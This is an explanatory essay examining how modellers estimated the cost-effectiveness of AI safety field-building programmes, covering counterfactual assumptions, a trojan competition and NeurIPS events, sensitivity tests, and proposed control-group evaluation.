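The effect also depends on what would have happened without the programme, which nobody observed. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* introduces the calculation with an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the programme, the same people would do research irrelevant to safety. The benefit is therefore 10 × 0.02 × 58, or 11.6 research years. If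 half of them would have worked on adversarial robustness anyway, the benefit falls to 5.8 years, and if all of them would have, it is zero.

For the real programmes, the modellers asked practitioners and the Center's staff what participants would have worked on otherwise. They call their assumptions "first-pass guesses" and say they gave most of them only a moment's thought. They assumed that the trojan competition permanently moved 2% of the later research of the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered. The cost figures imply a little over 200 entrants, so this is equivalent to at most about four people changing subject. The assumption is modest, but 1% or 4% would have been as easy to defend and would have roughly halved or doubled the long-term benefit.

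The estimate for the social is harder to believe. A reader who examined the code found that it assumed the social raised the average relevance of attendees' research by about 25%. The reader calculated that this meant each person gained roughly half a research year from one evening, and asked where the number came from. The estimate gives professors so much weight that a few of them changing direction could in principle justify the total, but there is no record that any did.

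The surge adds a problem that the modellers could hardly have allowed for, because the NeurIPS events took place in late 2022, just as ChatGPT came out. Suppose the workshop did move its attendees towards safety, but language models would have moved them just as far a year later. The workshop could then be credited with only the first year of the shift. With future work losing 20% of its value each year, a permanent shift is worth about five times as much as its first year, so the benefit would fall from 360 research years to about 70.

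The modellers tested how much their answers depended on the inputs. For the student programmes, changing labour costs or graduates' job prospects made little difference on a logarithmic scale. The result for the NeurIPS social was less stable, because higher labour costs could use up its small budget and leave nothing for participants. In both analyses, switching between two plausible views about which research is relevant could change the result a thousandfold. The summer course, for instance, does badly in the table mainly because the modellers assumed that it hardly changed what its students went on to study, which is the effect one would want to measure.

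The models also leave out interactions between programmes and diffuse effects on the wider field, which could make the true benefit much larger. They may count some benefits more than once, since one person could have entered the competition, attended the workshop and gone to the social, and each event would get full credit for any change of direction.

The modellers recommend that future evaluations compare participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. Entrants to the 2022 trojan competition have now had four years to publish, and entrants to the other NeurIPS competitions that year would make a reasonable control group.
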